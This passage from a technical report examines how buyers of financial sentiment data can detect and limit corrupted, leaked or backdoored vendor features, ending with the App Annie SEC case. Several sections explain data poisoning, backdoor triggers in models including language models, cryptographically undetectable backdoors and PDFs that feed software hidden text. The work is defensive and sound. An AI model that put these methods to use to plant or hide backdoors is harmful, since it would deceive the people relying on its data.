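*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to a 1994 work on credit scoring and criticises them for ignoring sample size. If nothing has changed, the number of articles multiplied by the PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of bins minus one. With three bins, this product exceeds 5.99 by chance 5% of the time, so a PSI of 0.0168 becomes statistically significant at about 356 articles. For an 80% chance of detecting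 a shift of this size, the buyer needs about 580 articles.

Small samples cause the opposite problem, false alarms. In simulations with ten bins and 50 observations, Potgieter and colleagues found an index of at least 0.25 in 24% of samples, although nothing had changed. In very large samples, a significance test will flag even trivial shifts. Potgieter and colleagues therefore propose choosing a tolerable shift in advance, such as five percentage points in any category. The shift in the example would fall within that tolerance.

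An alert doesn't show whether the vendor or the news has changed. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, warn that population stability measures cannot distinguish a real change in a population from a change in how it is measured. In their example, a credit model treats customers with more than two recent enquiries as risky. If a new lender checks everybody for marketing purposes, every customer gains an enquiry and some cross the threshold without becoming riskier.

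The index also misses changes that cancel out. If a vendor raises one company's scores and lowers another's by the same amount, the overall shares may stay the same. The leak of future returns also barely changes the index. It raises the variance of the scores from 1 to 1.01, which gives an index of about 0.00005, or 1/2,000 of the usual alert level.

### Comparing vendors

If the news has really improved, a second vendor's scores should rise too. Comparing vendors can therefore reveal a change at one of them, unless they copy each other, as some antivirus companies did. It can't reveal an error that both vendors took from the same false press release.

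Vendors' scores can also differ when no one has corrupted the data. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven language models score the same 1,946 transcripts of question-and-answer sessions between analysts and managers of large US companies. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.85 for sentiment, the highest of 13 measures, but only 0.32 for integrity, an aspect of corporate culture. A disagreement between two vendors about a company's integrity would therefore be weak evidence that either had corrupted its data. Pairs of models agreed no better when both reported high confidence.

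Models also score the same headlines differently. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, had models from six providers score how headlines from 2023 and 2024 would affect share prices. The standard deviation across providers was 12% to 39% of the average score, depending on the measure and the forecast period. When the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, four models rated the news good for the next day's price and two rated it bad.

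A single disagreement means little, so the buyer should look for patterns across many stories. In the example with a second, honest vendor, the difference between the leaked and honest scores correlates at about 0.2 with the later return. The buyer would need about 200 independent observations for an 80% chance of detecting that correlation.

Even then, the pattern may have another cause, because honest disagreement among models can also be related to returns. Cheng and colleagues found that when disagreement among models was one standard deviation greater, the share's return over the rest of the week was 0.12% lower, although this result concerns the size of the disagreement, not its direction.

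### Rescoring a sample of articles

A more direct check is to obtain the articles behind a sample of scores and score them again, by hand or with a language model. If the vendor's scores for a company are consistently higher than the new ones, the vendor may be favouring it. The number of articles the buyer needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ²

where δ is the average tilt and σ is the standard deviation of the differences between the vendor's scores and the new ones. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real tilt. For a tilt of 0.1 standard deviations and differences with a standard deviation of 1, the buyer needs 7.84/0.01 = 784 articles. At a minute per article, a person could score them in about 13 hours.

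If the vendor favours only one company in 500, a random sample of 784 articles will include one or two about that company. The average tilt across the whole feed is 0.0002, and detecting it would take 196 million articles. A buyer that suspects the vendor of favouring a particular company needs 784 articles about that company, and a small company may not receive that much coverage in several years.

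A buyer who doesn't suspect a particular company would have to test all 500. At the 5% level, this takes 392,000 articles and produces about 25 false alarms. Keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5% requires a stricter test, which takes about 2,240 articles per company, or 1.12 million in total. Detecting a larger tilt takes far fewer articles, and 32 about the favoured company are enough if the tilt is half a standard deviation.

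Less noisy rescoring also reduces the number, because it depends on the square of σ. Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 lowers it from 784 to 196. Suppose that the vendor's scores and those of each rescoring model agree as closely as the models in the transcript study, with a correlation of 0.85, and that their individual errors are independent:

| Method of rescoring | Standard deviation of the differences | Articles needed for a tilt of 0.1 |
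|---|---|---|
| Noisy method in the first calculation | 1.00 | 784 |
| One model | 0.55 | 235 |
| Average of three different models | 0.45 | 157 |
| Average of seven different models | 0.41 | 134 |

However many models the buyer adds, it still needs about 118 articles, because the vendor's own random errors remain.

Asking the same model several times helps less. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a language model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and 96% of the variance came from differences between the responses. Repeating the question could therefore remove only the remaining 4%. The task was forecasting, so the figure may differ for sentiment.

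The rescoring tool may also have its own tilt. *Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria* (Aravinthakshan, Srivastava and Nandwani, 2026) compared five tools with one person's labels for 400 social-media messages about companies facing shareholder lawsuits. Claude Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, agreed with the person on 86% of the messages, but in 49 of the 56 disagreements it called a neutral message negative. On a scale from −1 to 1, this lowers the average score by about 0.12, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. If a buyer rescored such messages with Haiku, an honest vendor would appear to have twice the upward tilt that the buyer is looking for. FinBERT would be a poor choice for this kind of text because it agreed with the person on only 54% of the messages.

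Averaging several models may not remove such a bias. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that an average of seven models ranked transcripts reliably on ten of their 13 measures, but gave reliable score levels on only five. A better method is to calculate the average difference between the vendor's scores and the new ones for each company, and check whether it is unusually large for the suspect company. This cancels any bias that the tool applies equally to all companies, but not a tendency to favour well-known ones.

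Rescoring also can't expose a false article, because an honest tool will give it the same score as the vendor did.

### Comparing the backtest with live results

If a vendor has leaked future returns into its history, the model will do worse in live trading than in the backtest, but this can take years to prove. Investors often measure a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average yearly profit above the return on cash divided by the standard deviation of that profit. The leak in the example doubles the correlation between forecasts and returns, so a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2 in the backtest would have a ratio of about 1 in live trading. After T years, the standard error of the live ratio is about 1/√T. The gap reaches two standard errors after four years, and it takes about eight years to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

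Live results usually fall short of backtests even with honest data. Competitors may find the same signal, or trading may cost more than expected. Buyers also pick the features with the best past results, which are partly due to luck. If a buyer tests 100 worthless features on ten years of data, the best will typically have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.8.

A more precise test compares how well the scores predict returns before and after the day the vendor began live delivery, which for RavenPack was in April 2009. A leak in the older scores would make them predict returns better than the live ones. Subscribers' trades can hide this difference in very short-term data by pushing prices in the direction of the live scores for a few seconds.

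The comparison works only if the buyer uses the feature. If a saboteur has made a useful feature look worthless, as with s − 0.1e, the buyer leaves it out of the model and has no live results to compare. A backdoor also doesn't affect live results until the attacker uses its trigger.

### Retraining without the feature

The buyer can train one model with the suspect feature and one without it, then compare their forecasts. A leaked feature will easily pass this test if the buyer runs it on the vendor's own history. In the example with two vendors, R-squared is 0.076 with both scores and 0.008 with only the honest vendor's score, so the buyer would keep the leaked feature.

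The result reverses on live scores without the leak. R-squared is −0.034 for the model trained with the leaked feature and still 0.008 for the other model. The buyer should therefore train both models on the history but test them on live scores that it saved as they arrived. It needs about 1,200 independent observations for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fund with 50 shares would collect these in 24 trading days if the shares moved independently, but it would take longer because shares tend to rise and fall together.

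A feature can be harmful without being corrupted, since a model can also learn accidental patterns from honest data. Removing a corrupted feature may make little difference if another vendor has copied it, because the model can use the copy. Testing by removal also misses a backdoor that barely changes the forecasts on ordinary days.

### Looking for the rows responsible

None of these tests directly identifies the training rows that harmed the model. Influence functions are meant to do this by estimating how the model would change if the buyer removed a row, without retraining it each time. A related measure, self-influence, shows how much training on a row improves the model's fit to that row. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains why this can expose false labels. The model fits a correctly labelled row well even without training on it, because other rows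 support it, but has to adjust specifically to fit a mislabelled one.

*Integrated Influence* (2025) adds that random mislabelling produces errors that differ from each other as well as from the correct examples. Its experiments flip 10% of the labels in random samples of 1,000 from two image datasets. When a vendor corrupts a whole column in the same way, the false rows are consistent with each other. The leaked future returns also make them fit better than clean rows, so their average self-influence is about 3% lower.

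*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) shows that influence functions also tend to underestimate the effect of removing many rows, particularly when a model has about as many parameters as training rows, or more. It describes simple poisoning attacks that escape detection for this reason, and a corrected method that finds them. But when a vendor has changed every row, removing the affected rows would leave nothing to train on, so the buyer has to remove the column instead.

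Influence methods might be more useful to the vendor than to the buyer, who seldom has the vendor's training data. *f-INE* (2025) added biased examples about Joe Biden and about abortion to the fine-tuning data of Llama 3.1 8B, then calculated how much each example had influenced the model's sentiment towards these subjects. A vendor could examine its own scoring model in the same way.

Methods that look for unusual cells also depend on most of the data being uncorrupted. According to Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, checking each column separately finds only extreme values, but a value can be normal for its column and still conflict with the rest of its row. Their cellHandler algorithm finds such conflicts using all the relations between columns, and took about half a second on a table of 1,000 rows and 50 columns. But if the vendor has edited the whole column, these methods treat the edited pattern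 as normal.

These methods work better against a backdoor that affects few rows. In the earlier example, a vendor marked 250 of 250,000 rows with a rare combination of relevance and sentiment, and the average return after those rows was more than twelve standard errors above the overall average. If the buyer keeps relevance scores from 90 to 100 and the sentiment scores have two decimals, there are 2,211 possible combinations, and the buyer can calculate the average return for each. By chance, the most extreme of these averages would be about 3.5 standard errors from the overall average, so the marked combination would stand out.

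Little published evidence shows how well these methods work with financial data. FILTER, the defence for vertical federated learning, did well on two tables of data, but it examines summaries that an ordinary vendor doesn't send. Zeng and colleagues note that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks, and that outsiders often can't repeat financial experiments because the data are private.

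### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors are undetectable in theory, but planting them takes more than control of the data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the loan amount.

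One method uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a hidden check to the finished model, so that the model changes its answer if the small details of an application contain a valid signature for the rest of the application. A bank that can only submit applications and read the answers has no efficient way to find a case where the altered model differs from the original.

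Their other method hides the backdoor even from a bank that can inspect the training data and every parameter. It works for certain simple kinds of model that use random numbers in training. The company follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data, but chooses numbers that only look random. The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- The attacker trains the model or controls its random numbers.
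- The tester has realistic limits on computing time.
- Certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. For one type of model these are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and for another a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

A feature vendor normally does not meet the first condition, because the buyer trains the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted by poisoning data would be detectable. The result matters more to a vendor that buys its scoring model from another company, or a buyer that receives a trained model along with the data.

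Later work has removed the second assumption for some models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that no test can find, however much computing power it uses. It also discusses an earlier extension to language models, which relies on a cryptographic technique that is still far too slow for practical use.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples has much less power. The attacker can plant a trigger rule only if the training procedure learns it from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

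Experiments with four language models supported this. Both the attack and the defender's reconstruction worked when the attacker's secret was a single position in the input, but neither did better than chance when finding the secret required solving a hard cryptographic problem.

The proof has two limits for a buyer of features. First, it concerns identifying the trigger, not noticing that a backdoor exists, and the defender needs examples with and without the trigger. Second, it doesn't strictly cover a feature vendor, who leaves the labels alone and chooses which rows to mark. A similar trade-off probably still applies, though. The vendor could escape the table of 2,211 combinations by using a more obscure mark, such as a checksum of all the digits in a record, but decision trees would be unlikely to learn it.

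A buyer can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) uses the fact that some answers can be calculated in many ways. If the true relation is linear and passes through zero, the forecast for an input x equals the forecast for x + u minus the forecast for u, for any u. The buyer can choose u at random to avoid running the model on the exact input the attacker prepared.

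This method works only if the true relation is close to a known simple form and the model is accurate on most inputs. A corrupted column can make the model wrong on nearly all inputs, leaving the buyer with almost no correct answers to combine.

### Why data alone cannot prove an attack or intent

Even without cryptography, a corrupted table can be identical to an honest one. Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, prove this for industrial control systems, where an attacker can rewrite the stored readings of one or more sensors. The argument carries over to sentiment scores. Suppose that a vendor delivers a column x:

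- In one case, the vendor is honest and x is the true sentiment.
- In the other, the true sentiment is x + 0.2v, where v is the trading volume, and the vendor has subtracted 0.2v from every score.

The buyer receives the same table in both cases, so any test that uses only the table must give the same result. Knowing that at most one column is corrupt doesn't help, and extra columns help only if the buyer already knows how they relate to the true sentiment. Shinohara and colleagues assume an attacker with complete knowledge and no limits on what it can change, so ordinary tests can still catch a less capable one. But to be certain, the buyer needs data that the attacker couldn't change, or an assumption about the attack, such as that there was a long period without one.

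A buyer of scores could use market prices, its own log of live scores or a set of articles scored by hand as the protected data. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) describes a test that has a mathematical guarantee and also starts from data known to be clean. The minimum amount of clean data such a test needs is still unknown.

Proving intent is harder still. Suppose a buyer has established that a vendor's scores favour one company by half a standard deviation. A bribed employee could have caused this, but so could a language model that associates the company's name with success. If both would produce the same scores, the buyer can only distinguish between them using other evidence, such as access logs, messages or trading records. In the Emulex case, the false press release could have been a malicious prank, but Jakob's bet against the shares showed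 that he stood to profit from it.

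## Technical and contractual controls on vendor features

A buyer can limit the damage from false vendor data without knowing whether an attack or an error caused it. For example, if a vendor sends a file of sentiment scores every evening and the buyer retrains its model monthly, the buyer's controls begin when each file arrives.

### Checking the file on arrival

Before sending the file, the vendor calculates its hash, a short code derived from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size. Changing a single score produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The vendor then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a digital signature. The buyer recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the vendor's public key, which the vendor provided when the buyer signed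 the contract.

A hash without a signature protects mainly against accidents. An intruder who can replace the file can also replace the hash that comes with it, but can't produce a valid signature without the vendor's secret key. The vendor should include the date and a serial number in the signed file. Otherwise an intruder could send the buyer an old file, which still has a valid signature.

A successful signature check proves that someone with the vendor's key signed exactly this file, but not that the scores in it are true. RavenPack could have signed the record that wrongly linked the SPS Commerce press release to NetSuite, and the signature would have been valid.

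The Australian Signals Directorate revised its guidance on AI supply chains in March 2026 with seven partners, including the US National Security Agency (NSA), according to the list of changes to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). According to the full text, which New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) also publishes under the same title, hashes and signatures verify data only against the source and miss any changes made before publication. Signing therefore protects data during delivery but does not protect against a false press release or a corrupted scoring model.

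A signature also doesn't show that every customer received the same file. Two subscribers to the same product can check this by comparing hashes, without sharing the licensed data.

### Datasets that changed after publication

Many collections of training images are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images themselves, perhaps years later. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could buy listed domains that had expired and put different images at the same addresses. In 2023, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year.

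Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a separate test, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M, and the resulting model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. They searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

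Dataset publishers can prevent the attack by listing a hash for every image, but rejecting every mismatch loses a lot of data. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or re-encode pictures, so a strict check would discard 62% of the surviving images, most of them probably harmless. A vendor's score file should never change on the way to the buyer, so a hash mismatch there is a much more useful warning.

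The maintainers of six of the datasets have since published hashes, and the most popular download program can check them. However, Carlini and colleagues list three large datasets that were released without hashes after the first version of their paper came out.

More recent work describes false data that hashing can't detect. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) studies PDF files that display one text to a reader and give another to software. Both texts are in the same file, so the hash matches. A vendor that scores company reports from PDFs could be fooled this way. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines Poison Fountain, a feed that generates a new document for every request. Each error that the researchers confirmed by hand appeared only once in 2,000 documents. Such a feed has no fixed original to hash, and searching the web for a known false passage can't show how far the false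 data has spread.

A buyer of features faces a similar risk if it tests a vendor's archive during a trial and downloads it again for training, because the vendor may have changed the archive in between, as Refinitiv did. If the buyer saves the hash of the trial copy, it can check whether the two downloads are identical.

### Storage, quarantine and release

The buyer stores Monday's file unaltered, with the arrival time from its own clock. In guidance written with five partner agencies, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the agency recommends a signed, append-only database, in which every change becomes a new entry and the old value remains. One way to build it is to link the hashes:

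hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, fileₙ, timeₙ)

H is the hash function, and each entry's hash hₙ depends on the previous entry's hash. If someone edits an old file, its hash and all the later ones no longer match. An insider could recalculate the whole chain, so the buyer should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor. The NSA advises checking the database before every training run. If the check fails, the buyer should stop the run and look for the changes.

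The file then goes into quarantine. The 2026 guidance that NCSC-NZ co-signed advises buyers to keep outside data on isolated systems and move it to internal ones only after automated tests. For sentiment scores, these tests include checks for shifts in the distribution and comparisons with other vendors' scores.

The speed of a change in vendor data is an unreliable sign of whether it is an attack. The NSA suggests that gradual changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones more likely to be attacks. But Refinitiv's scores changed abruptly in April 2020 because it had introduced a new method, and a bribed employee could raise one company's scores a little every week.

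Subscribers act on live trading scores within seconds, which leaves no time for long tests. The buyer can send the scores to the model after instant checks of the signature, format and range, and keep them out of the training data for several weeks so that the vendor and its other customers have time to find mistakes.

Carlini and colleagues estimate that Wikipedia editors reverse 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Data vendors can be much slower. RavenPack took about four months to correct the NetSuite record, and Kaspersky took up to eleven weeks to withdraw its false label for Panda's test program.

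Holding scores back for 60 trading days would remove only 2.4% of the rows from a ten-year table and increase the standard error of a fitted slope by about 1%. The delay does more harm to a model that depends on recent data. If a correction arrives during the wait, the buyer should add it as a separate value and keep the original.

After the wait, the buyer adds the file to the training table under a version number and records which versions each model uses. If the vendor reports in June that its March files were wrong, the buyer can identify the affected models and retrain them on an earlier version of the data.

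### A model to fall back on

Until the buyer has retrained the affected models, it needs a model that works without the suspect feature. Setting the feature to zero is a poor substitute because the other weights were trained with the feature present.

When a buyer drops one vendor's score, switching to a model trained without it can preserve more predictive power than replacing the score with zero. In an extension of the earlier example, where the return is r = 0.1s + e, two honest vendors each supply the true sentiment s plus independent noise with a variance of 0.25. A model trained on both scores gives each a weight of 0.044 and has an R-squared of 0.0088. Replacing one score with zero lowers the R-squared to 0.0064, which is 72% of the original. A separate model trained only on the other score gives it a weight of 0.08 and has an R-squared of 0.0079, which is 90% of the original.

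The buyer should train this fallback model in advance and regularly compare its forecasts with those of the main model. The buyer should also use the fallback model for a few days each year to make sure that the switch works.

### Limiting one feature's influence

A cap replaces any score beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. If true sentiment is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the effect of a cap depends on how tight it is:

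| Cap on the score | Largest possible forecast | Share of R-squared lost with honest scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited | 0% |
| ±3 | 0.30 | 0.04% |
| ±2 | 0.21 | 1.0% |
| ±1 | 0.13 | 9.7% |

Without a cap, a false score of 10 produces a forecast of 1.0, ten times the typical size. Capping the score at 2 limits the forecast to 0.21 and loses only 1% of the feature's predictive power. The loss would be larger if very large scores were more informative than the simple formula assumes.

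Capping also protects training. Suppose one faulty row is added to a table of 2,500 correct ones. A misplaced decimal point has turned its score into 50, and its return happens to be zero. That row reduces the fitted slope from 0.1 to 0.05. With scores capped at 2, it reduces the slope by only 0.2%.

The buyer should set the cap from scores it saved as they arrived, because a vendor that edits its archive could widen the normal range. Many scores have a natural limit, such as RavenPack's range from −1 to +1. A vendor can still send a plausible but false value within the cap, and a leak of future returns hardly changes the range.

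A limit on the feature's weight works better against a leak. In the example where the vendor adds 0.1e to every past score, capping the slope at 0.12, rather than using the fitted value of 0.198, raises R-squared on live scores the vendor has not altered from 0.0004 to 0.0095, close to that of a correctly trained model. The cap does no harm if the true slope is 0.1, but if the true slope is 0.2, the buyer loses 16% of the feature's predictive power.

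Decision trees have no single weight to limit, so the buyer can limit how far the main model's forecast may differ from the fallback model's. This also restricts the effect of a backdoor, whose trigger might otherwise cause a very large trade.

The NSA also suggests adding clean examples to outnumber the poisoned ones, if few are poisoned. This may not remove a backdoor, as the language-model experiments with 250 poisoned documents showed. It also can't help if the vendor supplies the added examples.

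### Contract terms

Some protection requires the vendor's cooperation, which the buyer should secure in the contract:

| Term | What to ask for | Case in which it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Warning before the vendor changes its sources, method or scoring model, and a period with both old and new scores | Refinitiv's unannounced changes in early 2021 |
| Point-in-time history | The original scores with their delivery times, and every restatement as a separate version | The seven different versions of I/B/E/S |
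| Provenance records | The source, time and model version behind each score, and a list of the vendor's own suppliers | Antivirus labels that vendors copied from each other |
| Audit rights | Access for an independent examiner to sample articles, scoring software and records of who changed what | Clerical errors whose cause Thomson did not find for almost six years |
| Incident notice | A deadline, such as three days, for reporting errors and intrusions | 1,716 missing ratings that Thomson restored, apparently without telling subscribers |

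The 2026 guidance that NCSC-NZ co-signed recommends audit rights and says that direct and indirect suppliers should report incidents as soon as they discover them. The NSA advises buyers to consider requiring a certificate that a dataset is free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromised data, a vendor that hasn't discovered an attack can sign it honestly.

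Trade secrets and publishers' licences keep most buyers from seeing the raw inputs, and they also hinder audits. An examiner who works at the vendor's offices and reports only the results could overcome both obstacles. But small customers may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

Neither guidance document covers restated histories or the vendor's liability for losses. If a contract limits that liability to one year's fees, a fund that pays $300,000 a year for a feed and loses $3 million because of false scores can recover at most 10% of its loss.

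The fund may also have to show how much of the loss the false scores caused. Its stored files and model versions make this easier, because the fund can use them to rerun each decision with the correct scores. The contract could set a fixed refund for each breach, such as a month's fees for an unannounced change, so that the fund wouldn't have to calculate its loss.

### Provenance standards and inventories

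Provenance records are most useful if all vendors use the same format. In 2023 the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, proposed eight standards for describing a dataset's origin and permitted uses. According to its *Data Provenance Standards* (2023), dataset descriptions at the time consistently included only one of the eight, the date the data were generated. Cybersecurity Dive reported that nineteen companies, including American Express and Mastercard, wrote version 1.0.0, which appeared in July 2024. According to CMS Critic, this version simplified the eight categories to three.

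The standards organisation OASIS Open has since set up a committee to develop them further. It says that Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, has built the descriptions into its model pages but that the industry still needs a common language for provenance.

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of a system's components. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what such an inventory should contain, and one of the list's seven groups of entries describes datasets. Other entries give a model's version, its hash and the model it was adapted from, or the outside services that a system calls. A fund could therefore list its sentiment feed in its inventory, and the vendor could name the language model behind the scores in its own. However, an inventory describes a dataset as a whole, so it wouldn't show which scores a vendor had changed.

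Few organisations use these inventories. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes this to limited awareness, immature tools and the work of keeping the inventories up to date. It cites a survey in which only about half of the respondents knew about inventories for ordinary software.

The available information is also incomplete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used a program to generate inventories for 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. Only 39% of the inventories listed any dataset. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, which overstates completeness because every inventory earned 20 points for basic fields. The study measures how well developers document public models, and commercial data vendors may do better or worse.

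### Several vendors and their shared weaknesses

A vendor's failure can also hurt a firm that doesn't use it, if the firm has lent money to one that does. Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, simulates this with 60 AI vendors and 220 banks. The banks use about 11 vendors each, and the largest vendor serves 194 banks. The simulation starts with one compromised vendor and repeats three steps for about a month:

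1. A compromised vendor has a 10% chance of infecting each other vendor with which it shares a customer, and an 18% chance of recovering.
2. It may impair the banks that use it. This is more likely for banks that rely heavily on the vendor and on AI. Each hit adds between 0.10 and 0.35 to a bank's impairment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. A bank with an impairment of at least 0.4 passes losses on to other banks through the debts between them. A bank fails if these losses exceed a set share of its capital.

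| Vendors compromised at the start | Average number of banks impaired at the peak | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| One of the most critical | 128 | $1,612 billion |
| Two of the most critical | 187 | $3,021 billion |
| One of medium importance | 71 | $194 billion |
| One of the least critical | 12 | None |
| Ten of the least critical | About 27 | Almost none |

Doubling the time vendors took to repair their systems raised the number of impaired banks in the first case from 128 to 152, which supports strict deadlines for reporting incidents. Leytes concludes that the concentration of customers at a few vendors matters more than the number of compromised vendors.

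All the data are artificial, and Leytes warns against reading the results as forecasts for real institutions. The model also treats poisoned data, service failures and data theft alike. Its most questionable assumption is that vendors can infect each other merely because they share a customer. Leytes acknowledges that real attacks would depend on shared software and login systems. The shared-customer assumption matters because, in the model, a compromise that starts at one critical vendor reaches 43 of the 60 vendors at its peak.

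The results for small vendors are also hard to reconcile with the model's rules. The average vendor shares a customer with 41 others. A vendor that shares customers with only ten others would have a 65% chance of infecting at least one of them in the first step, and the infection should usually spread to the large vendors soon after. Yet an infection that starts at one of the least critical vendors reaches only six vendors at its peak. The difference between large and small vendors may therefore be smaller than in the table.

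An individual buyer also gains less from extra vendors if they share a source, as with copied antivirus labels. Suppose that the buyer trains one model on each vendor's scores and uses the median forecast. One false score then can't push the result outside the range of the other forecasts, but a majority of false scores can. If each vendor has a 1% chance of compromise in a year, the chance that a majority is compromised depends on whether they share a source:

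| Number of vendors | All risks independent | Half of each vendor's risk comes from a shared source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.51% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.50% |

When vendors share a source, using three instead of one halves the risk, but using five barely reduces it further. The NSA and the 2026 guidance recommend combining several models, but the buyer must also keep the vendors' scores separate across models. If three models each use two of three vendors, one compromised vendor affects two of the models and can control the median.

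A buyer looking for a second vendor should ask its current vendor and each candidate which newswires, language models and cloud services they use. A slightly less accurate candidate with different suppliers may offer better protection than a more accurate one that depends on the same suppliers as the current vendor.

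## Legal duties of data vendors and their buyers

In September 2021, App Annie, which sold estimates of how mobile apps were performing, agreed to pay $10 million to settle fraud charges from the SEC, the US markets regulator. The SEC (2021) said this was the first time it had charged an alternative data provider with securities fraud.

### What App Annie told its clients

App Annie had two main products. Connect was free and showed companies how their own apps were doing. In return, each company gave App Annie its app-store login, which App Annie used to collect confidential figures on downloads, revenue and usage. The paid product, Intelligence, estimated the same figures for individual apps. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of App Annie Inc. and Bertrand Schmitt* (2021), more than 100 trading firms subscribed to Intelligence and paid more than other customers. App Annie suggested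 ways to use the estimates to trade ahead of earnings announcements.

App Annie told both groups that the estimates came from a statistical model that used Connect data only in aggregated, anonymous form. It also assured trading firms that the model did not use listed companies' Connect data, and that App Annie regularly checked its compliance with the rules on inside information.

The SEC found that these assurances were false for most or all of the period from late 2014 to mid-2018. App Annie did no regular compliance reviews and had no written policy on listed companies' data until April 2017. That policy excluded only the revenue figures of companies that earned more than 5% of their revenue from apps. The model used all the download and usage data from listed companies.

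After the model produced its estimates, a team of engineers in Beijing also compared them with the real, confidential figures and moved them closer by hand, especially for the apps that most interested the highest-paying subscribers. The team kept no record of its changes.

In 2016 the chief data scientist proposed an overhaul of the model. Bertrand Schmitt, the chief executive and co-founder, thought this would be too slow and expensive, and approved a step called "error-halving" instead. If an estimate missed the real figure by more than a set percentage, software cut the error in half. For example, an estimate of 1.5 million downloads for an app that had 1 million would become 1.25 million. The chief data scientist refused to help, so the engineers in Beijing introduced the step themselves. They spread the change over several months in 2017 so that subscribers would not notice.

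App Annie and Schmitt neither admitted nor denied the findings. The company paid $10 million. Schmitt paid $300,000 and accepted a three-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a listed company.

### Why accuracy tests would have missed it

The altered estimates were more accurate than the originals. Suppose the real figures vary around investors' expectations with a variance of 1, and the model's errors are independent of those figures and also have a variance of 1. The estimates then explain 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, of the variation in the real figures. If App Annie halves every error, the variance of the errors falls to 0.25 and the estimates explain 1/1.25, or 80%. A buyer who compared several vendors' estimates with the results companies later published would have had good reason to choose App Annie.

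Comparing a backtest with live results wouldn't have helped either, because App Annie already had the real figures when it delivered its estimates. Its live data therefore had the same advantage as its historical data, unlike data from a vendor that leaks future returns into an archive.

The buyer would have lost this advantage in June 2018, when App Annie learned of the SEC's investigation and stopped the alterations. In the example, a model trained on the improved estimates gives them a weight of 0.8. If the errors return to their full size, that weight is too high, and the share of variation the model explains falls from 80% to 32%. Retraining the model raises that share only to 50%.

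App Annie gave its customers a false account of the data's provenance, but it did not poison the data. Such a deception is hard to discover from the data itself. Asking the vendor may not work either, since App Annie gave some of its false assurances in reply to trading firms' questionnaires. Its sales staff did not know how the engineers altered the estimates, so they could repeat the false account in good faith. An auditor would have had a better chance of detecting the deception by comparing the model's output with the delivered files.

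### Commissioner Peirce's objection

The SEC charged App Annie under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and Rule 10b-5, which prohibit deception in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. But Patterson Belknap's *SEC Reaches Settlement with App Annie* points out that App Annie sold subscriptions and did not trade securities. The SEC relied on the fact that App Annie encouraged its customers to trade on its estimates and that they did.

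SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce objected that the settlement relied on too broad a reading of the "in connection with" requirement. A securities lawyer called the SEC's approach a "novel and bold theory of liability" in Bloomberg Law's *Alt Data Firms Face Heat From SEC, Clients After App Annie Case* (2021). But according to the law firm Akin Gump, the SEC had previously argued that lying to obtain non-public information can meet the requirement if the information can be used for profitable trades.

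Peirce's objection has some force. If any lie that helps sell data counts whenever the customer trades on the data, a lot of false advertising by financial data vendors becomes securities fraud. The case against App Annie was relatively easy to make because the company marketed its estimates specifically for trading. The case settled, so no court ruled on the SEC's theory.

The same theory could apply to a vendor that promises point-in-time data and then secretly edits the archive to improve backtests. It would not cover accidental errors, such as the clerical errors in I/B/E/S, because Rule 10b-5 requires intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness.

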